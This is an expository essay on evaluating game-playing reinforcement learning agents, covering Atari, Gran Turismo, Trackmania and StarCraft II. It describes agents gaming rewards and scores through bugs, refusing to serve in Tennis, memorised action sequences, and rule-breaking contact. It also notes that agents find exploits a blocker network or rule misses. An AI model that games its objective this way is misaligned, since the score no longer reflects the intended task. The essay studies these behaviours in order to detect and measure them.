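A narrow strategy doesn't always score well. In Seaquest, most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right, occasionally hitting something, until they ran out of oxygen. The best of them averaged 2,850 points, compared with a human average of 42,055. Training got stuck on this strategy because it is simple to find and easily beats random play. Someone comparing two weak agents might still mistake a higher score for better all-round play.

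Tennis is a stranger case, because the agent exploits the score by not playing. The game score is the points the agent wins minus the points it loses, and a weak agent loses nearly all of them. Some agents learn never to serve, so no rally starts and the score stays at zero. The human average listed by Ecoffet and colleagues is −8. If the random score is $r$, an agent that refuses to serve has a human-normalized score of

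$$\frac{0-r}{-8-r}$$

which is above 100% for any $r$ below −8. If random play loses by 24 points, for instance, it is 24/16 = 150%. By the usual reading, this agent is superhuman at tennis. The five-minute rule in SABER, which ends an episode if the agent earns no reward, would shorten the standoff but leave the score at zero. An event log exposes the strategy immediately, because it is empty.

### The Breakout tunnel

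When DQN tunnels through the wall in Breakout, every point still comes from knocking out a brick, which is the player's goal, and no brick scores twice. Human players dig tunnels too, but the strategy can look like an exploit at first because the ball scores many points behind the wall while the agent does almost nothing.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the same strategy using an evolution strategy algorithm. The strategy is sound, but their best Breakout policy often fails to carry it out. It scored 105.7 ± 158, and from some starting positions it lost quickly with only a few points.

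### Four behavioral metrics

Watching videos works for a few episodes, but a benchmark with 57 games needs something faster. A behavioral metric is a number computed from what the agent did. The following four are easy to get from an event log:

$$M = \frac{n_{e^*}v_{e^*}}{S} \qquad R = \frac{T_{\text{revisited}}}{T} \qquad P = \frac{L}{S} \qquad V = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{x}}$$

$M$ is the share of the score from the most repeated event $e^*$, with ties going to the event worth the most points. Events count as the same only if they involve the same object in the same place on the same level. $R$ is the share of playing time $T$ that the agent spends in states it had already visited and left in that episode. $P$ is progress per point, where $L$ is the number of levels or rooms the agent has reached or completed. $V$ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, either across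 test episodes or across training runs.

Here is a constructed example. In an invented game, each level has ten rooms with one coin each. A coin pays 100 points, and finishing a level pays 500. One room on the first level also has a gem worth 100 points that reappears every six seconds because of a bug. Three policies play five episodes each, for a total of 2,000 seconds:

- Policy A plays normally and finishes 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 levels, spending 200 seconds going back through rooms it has already visited.
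- Policy B collects five coins in each episode and then stays with the gem, which it picks up 50, 55, 55, 55 and 60 times.
- Policy C also collects five coins per episode, but it finds the gem in only one episode and picks it up 275 times.

All three average 6,000 points. If random play scores 0 and people score 3,000, each has a human-normalized score of 200%.

| Metric (constructed example) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
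|---|---|---|---|
| Human-normalized score | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| Share of score from the most repeated event | 8% | 92% | 92% |
| Share of time in revisited states | 10% | 83% | 83% |
| Rooms reached per 1,000 points | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation / mean, across episodes | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

The first three metrics separate A from the other two, and the last separates B from C. B has the steadiest scores, so a low spread only means that a policy is reliable, which an exploit can be too. A high spread isn't proof of a bug either, since $V$ is 1.65 for the Q*bert policy that found the bug and 1.49 for the Breakout policy that dug a tunnel.

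Results from Montezuma's Revenge show why progress per point is useful. Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration that scored 71,500 points without finishing level 3. The second version of Go-Explore found sequences that scored only 35,200 to 51,900 points but all finished level 3. Every later level is nearly identical to level 3, and the policies trained on these sequences solved 49.7 levels on average with a mean score of 666,474, or about 75 levels per million points. The best single episode, with no time limit, reached 1,441 levels and 18,003,200 points, or about 80 levels per million. An agent that stayed in the first treasure room until it had a million points would have completed no levels.

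That episode also shows how much $R$ depends on what counts as the same state. Each of the 1,441 levels is new if the level number is part of the state, but otherwise the agent spent more than 28 hours replaying what is essentially one level. People who set records also have to replay it many times. At 12,500 points per level, the human record of 1,219,200 corresponds to almost 100 levels, unless the player used the curse.

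No threshold works for every game, so it helps to compute the metrics for people as well and to watch the episode when a value is unusual. A perfect Pong player gets all its points from one event, winning a rally. The policies that wait for the key in Montezuma's Revenge would have a high $R$ because they pace between two rooms, but this helps them finish levels faster.

Someone also has to choose the events and define progress for these metrics, which is harder in a game without levels. The metrics can miss an exploit that the agent uses only once, such as a glitch that skips half a level, because it would raise the agent's progress per point.

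### Sticky actions and memorized play

An agent can also earn points from legitimate events without having learned to play. Because the Atari emulator is deterministic, an agent could memorize a long sequence of actions and replay it without using the screen at all.

The search phase of Go-Explore produces this kind of sequence. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. If the traffic is identical each time, a search will eventually find a lucky series of steps between the cars. The search will choose this route over a bridge further along because the route is shorter, but the route will fail as soon as the traffic changes.

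The older safeguard, which begins each episode with "do nothing" actions, gives only 31 different starts, and the game is still deterministic after that. In some games it has little effect. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report results for twelve Q*bert policies, counting different training times separately, and nine of them each got the same score in all 30 test episodes.

Sticky actions are a stricter test. Toromanoff and colleagues had the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which roughly imitates a person who presses a button slightly late or holds it too long. If a memorized route contains $k$ moves that the agent must start at exactly the right step, the chance that all of them start on time is $0.75^k$, which is 5.6% for ten moves and 0.3% for 20. Unlike a memorized route, a policy that responds to the screen can correct for a late jump.

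Salimans and Chen tried both tests on their agent. The "do nothing" starts made little difference, and most episodes still matched or beat the demonstration's score. Sticky actions reduced the average from 74,500 to 10,000. Replacing 1% of the agent's actions with random ones had a similar effect, lowering it to 8,400. The agent had evidently learned something close to a single playthrough. Still, 10,000 points is 210% of the human average of 4,753 in Ecoffet and colleagues' table, down from 1,567%, so the agent remains "superhuman" by that baseline.

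A drop in score with sticky actions doesn't by itself prove memorization, because sticky actions make the game harder for everyone. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) gives only anecdotal evidence that such disturbances also significantly reduce human players' scores, though less than the agent's. A proper test would have people play with sticky actions too and compare the percentage of their scores that humans and the agent lose.

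The choice of test matters for some well-known claims. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57 was tested without sticky actions when it beat the human baseline on all 57 games. They tested their own final policies with both sticky actions and random starts. In Gravitar, a space shooter, the search phase found action sequences that averaged 13,385 points, but the final policies averaged 7,588 under these conditions.

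However, sticky actions don't stop score exploits. Mhammedi and Cohan had them on throughout the search that found the new bug in Montezuma's Revenge. A few delayed button presses don't ruin a loop that the agent can restart after a mistake, or a strategy of refusing to serve in Tennis.

### Do exploits count as legitimate play?

There is a good case for counting points earned through bugs. The researchers told the agent to maximize the score, and it did. The bugs are part of the game as it was sold, and the agent was given no rule against using them. Ecoffet and colleagues regard the discovery of the treasure room curse as a sign of how creative optimization can be, and suggest that companies could use such agents to find bugs before releasing a game. This bug was already known, and they cite a list of hidden features in Atari games as their source for it. Human players look for glitches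 too, and speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, spend years practicing how to use them.

It is also hard to say what an exploit is. Baiting an enemy in Q*bert uses only things that the designers put in the game on purpose. Mhammedi and Cohan accept waiting for a key but not trading it for points at the skull's platform. Researchers usually make these decisions after seeing what the agent does, and they don't all make the same ones:

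| Researchers | Exploit | What they did with the points |
|---|---|---|
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | Q*bert bug | Included them in the mean |
| Garmulewicz and colleagues | Montezuma's Revenge bug | Left them out of the mean but reported them as the maximum |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Treasure room curse | Removed the sequences before training the final policies |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | Skull platform bug | Blocked it during the search |
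| Mhammedi and Cohan | Reappearing key | Allowed it |

All of these choices are defensible and the papers disclose them, but they make the scores hard to compare. In a table comparing methods, Garmulewicz and colleagues list their maximum score of 804,900 with Salimans and Chen's 74,500, even though the two agents were not doing the same thing.

The argument that the score is the objective supports the claim that an algorithm is good at maximizing scores, but it is weaker support for a comparison with people. The tester behind the usual Atari baseline had two hours of practice per game and probably didn't know about the curse. When the algorithm's score relies on a glitch and the human's doesn't, their ratio mostly measures how many points the glitch is worth. Letting human players use the glitch too would make the comparison fair, but it would also make the "human level" much higher.

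Speedrunners have had the same problem, and they solved it by keeping separate leaderboards. In many games, one category allows any glitch and another, usually called "glitchless", bans them. Each game's players write down what counts as a glitch, often after long arguments. They don't regard either category as the real one. They also separate out tool-assisted runs, in which the player slows the game down or reloads a saved state to correct mistakes.

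Benchmarks could do the same by reporting an unrestricted score and a glitchless score, each with a human baseline from people playing under the same rules. Tool-assisted results would need their own category. Salimans and Chen's demonstration would belong there, since they recorded it with a tool that let them rewind the game, and so would the scores from Go-Explore's search phase. That phase beat the human average in all 55 games Ecoffet and colleagues tested, scoring 999,975 points in Q*bert and 999,900 in Road Runner. Both games have known exploits, so it would be worth checking how the search earned those points before calling them superhuman play.

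Enforcing a glitchless category is harder for agents than for people. A speedrunner can read the rules, but an agent that trains on the score keeps searching for anything they fail to cover. In *Trial without Error*, researchers trained a neural network to block actions that would get a Road Runner agent killed on Level 1. They warn that the agent may find ways of dying that look different from the network's training examples, and so learn a new version of the exploit. The detectors for Montezuma's Revenge have a similar weakness, since each recognizes one known bug. A list of banned glitches therefore needs a version number, and old results need checking again when someone adds to it. Researchers can only recheck those results if the event logs or recorded episodes were published with the scores.

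## Checking racing agents against the rules and against human driving

Lap times and finishing places don't add up points from separate events, so they are closer to the intended goal than most Atari scores and harder to game. An agent that circled for points, as the CoastRunners agent did, would never set a lap time. Checking a racing agent therefore means finding out whether it covered the distance without leaving the track, touching the walls or interfering with other cars.

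The usual formula also stops working, because a car with random controls may never finish a lap. Researchers compare the agent with the fastest human lap instead. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained agents to drive alone against the clock in a realistic PlayStation racing simulator. In one setting, the agent's best lap took 75.913 seconds, and the fastest of 52,303 human players took 76.062. If the game's built-in driver, at 86.899 seconds, stands in for random play, the agent's human-normalized score is

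$$\frac{86.899-75.913}{86.899-76.062}\approx 101\%$$

The human-normalized score is 239% with the median human lap of 82.300 seconds in the denominator. The agent beat the best human by only 0.15 seconds, or 0.2%. With margins this small, one illegal shortcut per lap can decide whether an agent counts as superhuman.

### Reward terms and what they were meant to stop

An agent gets a lap time only once per lap, which is too rare to learn from. Fuchs and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent at each step for how far the car advanced along the center line of the track. Circling in one spot earns no net reward, because moving backward along the center line cancels the reward for moving forward.

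Progress had a different loophole. In training, rewards count for less the further away they are, so the agent had little incentive to brake now for the sake of a faster exit later. Without a further penalty, its policies didn't brake for sharp curves at all and ground along the walls instead. A fixed penalty for touching a wall didn't help. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still. A penalty that grows with the car's kinetic energy worked:

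$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} - c_w\lVert \mathbf{v}_t\rVert^2 \quad \text{while the car touches a wall}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{prog}}$ is the progress, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the car's velocity and $c_w$ scales the penalty. The penalty for scraping a wall is four times as large at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h.

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe GT Sophy, a Sony AI agent that also races against other cars. Their off-course penalty has a similar form:

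$$R_{\text{off}} = -(s'_o - s_o)\,(s'_{\text{kph}})^2$$

The first factor is the time the car spent off course since the last step, and $s'_{\text{kph}}$ is its speed in kilometers per hour. The agent also earns no progress while off course. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h and corners are easy to cut, squaring the speed produced enormous values, so the team used the unsquared speed there and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes, which are tight sequences of turns.

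The table lists the main terms. The two steering terms come from a later agent that drives from camera images (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024, *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*).

| Term | What the agent gains or loses | Behavior the term targets |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Gains distance along the center line | Slow driving |
| Off course | Loses more for longer and faster excursions | Cutting corners |
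| Wall contact | Loses more for longer and faster contact | Grinding along walls, or using them to change direction |
| Passing | Gains or loses with its position relative to nearby cars | Following a fast rival instead of overtaking |
| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount, whoever is at fault | Pushing cars off the road |
| Rear-end collision | Loses with the square of the speed difference | Bumping a car from behind |
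| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | Loses an extra fixed amount | Avoidable contact at high speed |
| Steering change | Loses with the size of each change | Sudden large steering movements |
| Steering history | Loses for reversing direction within a short time | Inconsistent steering |

Wurman and colleagues made the passing term symmetric to rule out a scoring loop in advance. The agent loses as much reward for falling back as it earns for gaining the same ground. Without that penalty, it could keep earning reward by repeatedly letting a rival through and overtaking it again, like the StarCraft agents that waited for enemy shields to regrow.

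Even with these penalties, an agent may break a rule when doing so earns more reward than the penalty removes. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) give a weight of 6 to the penalty for any contact with another car and 3 to the reward for gaining ground on a rival. If they measure position in meters, as Wurman and colleagues do, one step of contact removes as much reward as gaining two meters on one rival adds. A gentle bump that gains five meters would then increase the agent's total reward, unless the separate penalty for speed difference outweighed the gain.

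A penalty can also help an agent learn to drive. When Wurman and colleagues removed the off-course penalty, the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%, and the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, so breaking the rules didn't help in that case. A checker can use the reward function to decide which violations to look for, but needs the driving record to see whether the agent still commits them.

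### Lines and lap times in time trials

The agent trained by Fuchs and colleagues beat the best human lap in all three settings, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds. They call its paths "qualitatively similar" to those of the best human players. Without seeing any human driving, it learned the standard racing line, which enters a curve on the outside, touches the inside and leaves on the outside. Limiting its steering and pedal changes to what a person can do with a physical wheel and pedals made little difference to its lap times.

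The agent uses a familiar strategy with very little margin for error, and its advantage seems to lie mostly in precision. Its times over ten consecutive laps had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, compared with 480 for a driver in the top 1%. An expert who raced in two of the same settings called the agent's driving very aggressive. He said he could technically drive the same path, but would hit the wall in 999 out of 1,000 attempts.

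The human record also has to come from the same version of the game. An update in April 2020 changed how one of the cars handled, which made the old human times useless for comparison in two of the three settings. Fuchs and colleagues retrained the agent in one of those settings, compared it with a new set of 71,005 players, and found a lead of 0.09 seconds.

GT Sophy's lines contained something new. In July 2021, three top drivers tried to beat its lap times while watching a "ghost" of its car on the track, and all three failed:

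| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

Fraga said that the agent carried more speed into corners without losing any on the exit, and that drivers had never realized this was possible. Gallo later improved his time to 114.181 seconds, faster than the lap that had beaten him. He had also practiced more by then, so the ghost may not account for all of the improvement. But if people can copy a line and go faster, the line is a sound strategy, even if it looked strange at first.

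Vasco and colleagues' camera-based agent races without a map of the track, using a 64-by-64-pixel image and data on the car's own motion. They compared it with more than 130,000 players on each of three tracks. It beat the fastest player in 94.0% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa. In one Monza chicane, it gained 0.24 seconds on the best human by staying closer to the track limits and slowing down only 16.5% as much.

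When a racing line runs this close to the track limits, the definition of those limits matters. Vasco and colleagues count a car as off course when at least three tires are outside, as do Wurman and colleagues. But under the instructions in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a single tire outside is enough. A lap with two tires outside would therefore be legal only under the first definition. The difference could easily affect these agents, since Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* describes GT Sophy using as much of the curb as possible.

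### GT Sophy against champion drivers

Racing against people involves rules that are harder to quantify. Human judges called stewards review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. The game then slows the penalized car to 100 km/h in certain zones for the length of the penalty.

A finishing place therefore already reflects the time lost to any penalties, but that loss can be small. In one second at 100 km/h, a car covers a distance that would take a third of a second at 300 km/h. The penalty therefore slows the car by about two thirds of a second, plus the time lost braking and accelerating again. An illegal move that gains more time than that improves the result.

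In 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese drivers in two contests of three races each. The eight finishing places earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, doubled at Sarthe. The humans won the first contest, in July, by 86 to 70. Wurman and colleagues don't break down GT Sophy's defeat by penalties, so it is unclear how much of it came from breaking rules and how much from weaker racing.

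Before the October rematch, GT Sophy's developers improved its training procedure, enlarged its neural network, made small changes to its rewards and inputs, and trained it against a better mix of opponents. GT Sophy won by 104 to 52.

The team also chose carefully which version to race. They filtered thousands of saved policies by lap time, time off course and collisions, and a committee then watched videos and took reports from test drivers into account. At Sarthe, the agent used one policy for the crowded first 2,100 meters and a slightly more competitive one after that. (A friendly race with the starting policy throughout had similar results.)

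Even so, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received smaller penalties for leaving the course. There were too few penalties to show that the agent drove less fairly than the humans, but enough to show that it hadn't fully learned the rules.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the rules affected GT Sophy's driving. Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty and had the resulting agents race the October version. The agents became notably more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike, which their finishing places alone wouldn't show.

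### Races against the game's own drivers

Lee and colleagues extended the camera-based agent to races with other cars. The agent started last, behind 19 cars controlled by the game, and drove four laps. They measured its winning margin, which is its distance from the best other car at the finish, and the total time it spent touching other cars. Plotting the margin against the contact time is a good way to report the result because it shows whether an agent gets its lead by pushing other cars.

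The agent had the largest margins in Tokyo and did about as well as GT Sophy at Spa. At Sarthe it beat most of the human champion Mikail Hizal's results, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. Lee and colleagues had selected policies whose collision time was shorter than the longest they observed for the champion, which is a lenient limit.

"Champion-level" is also an indirect comparison, since Hizal and the agent each raced against the game's cars and never against each other. The built-in driver in the previous game was slower than 54% to 83% of human players in Fuchs and colleagues' data. The human data for the comparison are limited, too. Each player had three attempts per track and could restart after a spin, while each saved policy drove 500 races.

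Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the reward terms. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to design rewards for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Their system trained agents on several of the proposed reward functions, and a second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents' driving and picked the best one. One of the researchers then wrote feedback for the next round.

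Some agents took illegal shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues did not rank them by finishing place alone. They set limits on collision time and time off course, using the worst values from five training runs of GT Sophy, and moved any agent that exceeded these limits to last place. All ten final agents from the full system stayed within the limits, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the feedback instead of a person, only three of ten did. One of those three also finished higher than GT Sophy, so the automatic system could produce a fast, acceptable driver, but not reliably.

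These limits identify the worst offenders, but an agent just under them is treated the same as one that never touches another car. They also favor GT Sophy, which passes by definition.

### Trackmania and its physics

Trackmania is a series of games in which players race against the clock, often on tracks made by other players. *Reinforcement Learning with Elastic Time Steps* (2024) notes that its physics are realistic but that it has no car damage or crash detection. A car that hits a wall therefore loses only time. Many skilled techniques also look strange to someone who knows only real cars, so the rules of motor racing are the wrong standard for judging an agent's driving.

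One of these techniques is the "neo-slide", a precise sequence of steering and braking that preserves speed around corners. Yosh, a YouTuber, found that his agent didn't learn it by trial and error, because a badly executed slide is worse than none. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* (2024) explains that Yosh then rewarded every neo-slide, whether or not it helped. According to The Autopian's *How a YouTuber spent years teaching AI how to beat him*, the agent snaked down the straights to collect the reward. After Yosh removed the reward, the agent gradually dropped the slides that didn't save time.

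Yosh called this agent unbeatable, but human players soon exploited shortcuts on all three of its tracks, which had no checkpoints along the way. On the simplest track, a professional commentator who avoided shortcuts needed more than ten hours to beat the agent's time of 29.00 seconds with a 28.98.

Yosh later trained an agent on A01, the first track in its game, where the human record was 23.79 seconds. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that the learned policy reached 23.75 by itself, and that a helper program that held the best drift angle cut this to 23.72. Yosh then trained on each section separately and ran a brute-force search for oddities, which found a slightly misaligned seam in the road. Hitting the seam makes the car pop up and start a downhill jump earlier. The final time was 23.64.

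This run beat the record by 0.15 seconds, only 0.04 of which came from the learned policy alone. Using the seam isn't obviously degenerate, since the aim in Trackmania is to finish as fast as possible. But as with the Atari glitches, a fair report would list the 23.75 and 23.64 times separately.

Another project, Linesight, has beaten ten of twelve world records in an official Trackmania campaign. Its developers label all its runs as tool-assisted and forbid users to submit them to the official leaderboards. The human records need checking too. PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers* reports that one player admitted setting some of his times with the game slowed to 40–80% of normal speed.

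### What to measure besides lap time

Most of what a lap time leaves out is easy to compute from a log of the car's position, speed, steering and contacts:

| Metric | What to compute | Where people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-contact time | Seconds per lap touching a wall | Nowhere |
| Time off course | Seconds per lap outside the limits | How many tires count |
| Car collision time | Seconds per race touching another car | Nowhere |
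| Steering reversals | Sharp changes of steering direction per minute | What counts as sharp |
| Distance from human lines | Average sideways gap between two paths | Which drivers to compare |
| At-fault collisions | Collisions per race that stewards blame on the agent | Every incident |

It's better to report safety infractions and speed separately than to combine them into one score. The Learn-to-Race competition, which *Learn 2 Rage* (2024) describes, scored safety infractions together with average speed. That is an improvement on scoring speed alone, but a combined score still lets an agent make up for infractions by driving faster.

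The steering-history penalty can be adapted to define steering reversals. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in steering angle at step $t$. A reversal occurs when $\delta_t$ and $\delta_{t-1}$ have opposite signs and both exceed a threshold in magnitude. Lee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.014 radians, or about 0.8 degrees. The human and agent logs must be converted to the same time step, because GT Sophy acts 10 times a second while people's steering wheels send 60 signals a second.

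To compare racing lines, divide the track into $N$ points and record how far each car is from the center line at each one. If the agent's position is $y_k$ and the human's is $y_k^h$, the average gap is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|y_k-y_k^h\right|$$

*Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) shows that this is practical in Trackmania. The researchers wrote a plugin that logs the car's position, sampled 1,000 points along each edge of the track, and used the nearest points to calculate where the car was between the edges. In Gran Turismo, Fuchs and colleagues had the path of every competitor's best lap, so they could have quantified "qualitatively similar".

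$D$ is hard to interpret unless we know how much good drivers differ from one another. If two top-ten players are typically half a meter apart, an agent half a meter from the record-holder is driving normally. The largest gap is also worth reporting, because a single illegal shortcut can have little effect on the average.

### Why fault needs stewards

The Gran Turismo software reports when two cars touch but not who is to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried several ways to infer blame from the situation. The more accurately they tried to model it, the more aggressive the agents became, until stewards and test drivers objected. One likely reason is that an agent trained against a definition of fault learns which kinds of contact the definition misses. For the final races, the researchers penalized every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would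 probably consider unacceptable.

The extra rule for Sarthe counts any collision in a curve as unsporting unless a rival hit the agent from behind. If a rival hits the agent from the side in a curve, the agent is therefore "at fault", even if it did nothing wrong. The alternative of raising the penalty for all collisions had made the agent drive very timidly.

Fault in a rear-end collision depends on what each driver could expect. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. If the agent is close behind and doesn't allow for this, it hits the car in front and gets the penalty, although the human's early braking helped cause the collision. A formal rule would have to define how early is too early to brake for every corner and every level of skill. Stewards also consider the consequences, so they may treat a light touch that sends a rival off the track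 differently from a harder one after which nobody loses a place.

Human judgments aren't perfectly consistent either. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to watch pairs of agents and choose the one that better combined winning with good sportsmanship. The ten people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1's choices matched theirs 74.1% of the time when it had both video and driving data, but only 63.0% with video alone. These judgments were about overall driving, so agreement about fault in a single collision could be higher or lower.

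At least two stewards should therefore judge each incident without knowing which car the agent is driving, and researchers should publish how often the stewards agree. The stewards may still recognize the agent if one car's lap times vary by only a few hundredths of a second.

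## Separating strategy from speed and information in real-time games

Limiting a racing agent's steering and pedal inputs to human rates barely changed its lap times in time trials, so superhuman speed added little there. Speed matters much more in games where a player commands dozens of units at once or has a quarter of a second to block a punch. Researchers can find out how much speed and extra information contribute to a win by measuring how fast the agent acts, how fast it reacts and what it sees, then bringing all three close to human levels and testing it again.

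### AlphaStar's ten wins

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, although TLO normally played Zerg. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019 and broadcast one more game, which a modified AlphaStar lost to MaNa.

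StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports an average APM of 277 for the agent, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and an average delay of 350 milliseconds between the agent's observation and action. It concludes that the agent won through better decisions, not "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

Many viewers disagreed. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's number was high because of rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

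Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from the replay files that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) in its second game against MaNa, who averaged 270. Their highest rates over five seconds were 495 and 615 APM. MaNa's higher peak came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while it moved its units around danger, picked off the most vulnerable enemies and used special abilities to disable others.

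Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals, who often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but mostly peaked between 200 and 350 in combat. He found no clear case above 400 to 450 once he discounted repeated clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, and six times it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds in combat. Korzekwa decided by eye what counted as combat, and he isn't an expert player, but the gap is large enough that some misjudgments wouldn't close it. He thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he considers this harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics did.

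### Two players with the same average

An average can hide this. Suppose two players each give 1,800 orders in a ten-minute game, which consists of 120 five-second windows, 12 of them containing fights. The steady player gives 15 orders in every window, while the bursty player gives 12 in each quiet window and 42 in each window with a fight.

| Constructed example | Steady player | Bursty player |
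|---|---|---|
| Average APM | 180 | 180 |
| Median APM over five seconds | 180 | 144 |
| 95th percentile over five seconds | 180 | 504 |
| Orders per second in fights | 3 | 8.4 |
| Share of orders given in fights | 10% | 28% |

If 20 units each need an order during a fight, the steady player gets to 15 of them, while the bursty player can give all 20 two orders each.

A comparison of speed needs the whole distribution of action rates over short windows, especially the top 1% or 0.1%. It should count only effective actions, not commands that change nothing. In a quick experiment, Korzekwa played one game normally and another with lots of pointless commands. His actions per minute rose from 50 to 130, but he thought he played about equally well.

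Even the full distribution can mislead. If the bursty player's 12 fast windows had all come in the first minute, the top three rows of the table would be the same, but the speed would have won no fights. The log has to record what was happening in each window as well as the number of actions.

The AlphaStar that played in December was limited to an average of 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. DeepMind took these values from human play, but human peaks include a lot of hotkey spam, while the agent could use the same number of actions for precise orders in a fight. A limit of 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 actions, more than the bursty player needs, and the agent could use them all within one second.

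### Stricter limits on the later version

For a second evaluation in 2019, DeepMind worked out new limits with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three main restrictions:

- The agent could carry out at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute.
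- About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also chose how long to wait before its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds.
- It had to move a camera around the map. It got little more than the owner and position of enemy units outside the camera's view, and could carry out some actions, such as placing buildings, only within it.

In the constructed example, the new cap would take 20 orders away from the bursty player in every fight but lower the average only from 180 to 156 APM.

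Vinyals and colleagues also report the distribution of effective actions per minute, as counted by the game:

| Race | Player | Average | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | People | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | People | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | People | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

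(AlphaStar's peaks can exceed 264 because the game counts actions differently from the agent's limiter.)

AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than people's, but its peaks were much lower. People had the higher average in raw actions per minute (APM), which counts every action. For Terran, Vinyals and colleagues report raw averages of 260 APM for people and 200 for AlphaStar. About a third of the human actions had no effect, compared with less than a tenth of AlphaStar's.

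The human peak of 4,166 actions per minute (APM) is 69 per second, which nobody can do with separate key presses. Zerg players can hold down a key to produce many units at once, so some of the highest human rates probably come from keys repeating. The table also doesn't separate fights from the rest of the game. Better evidence comes from replays that players posted after games against what they suspected was AlphaStar. In those he examined, Korzekwa saw peaks of at most 380 APM, and they didn't occur in combat.

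The average delay has the same weakness as the average action rate. Suppose the agent waits $w$ milliseconds between observations and an event happens at a random moment. The average reaction time is then

$$110 + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w^2]}{2\,\mathrm{E}[w]}\ \text{ms}$$

If AlphaStar always waited exactly 370 milliseconds between looks at the game, its reaction times would range from 110 to 480 milliseconds and average 295. But it chose its own waits, so it could look often during a fight and rarely at other times. Measuring the time from a threat's appearance on the agent's camera to the first order that responds to it would be more informative, especially if the fastest 1% of these times were reported as well as the average.

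### How much of AlphaStar's result survived

The restricted AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European server against people who had opted in to the experiment. Its final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues calculate that these ratings put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

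AlphaStar was still far better than almost everyone, but it no longer looked unbeatable. Vinyals and colleagues tested their rating method on recent games by TLO, whose average rating from Blizzard was 6,336. By the paper's formula, AlphaStar's rating of 6,275 gave it a 46% chance of beating a player at that level. About six months earlier, it had beaten TLO five times in a row.

The new limits aren't the only reason for the change. The December agents played one race against the same race on one map, and TLO was not using his usual race. The later agents had to handle all three opposing races on four maps, though they also trained for 44 days instead of 14. A controlled experiment gives a clearer picture of what the action limit did. Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified Protoss agents under different limits and rated them against a fixed group of other agents:

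| Action limit, as a share of AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
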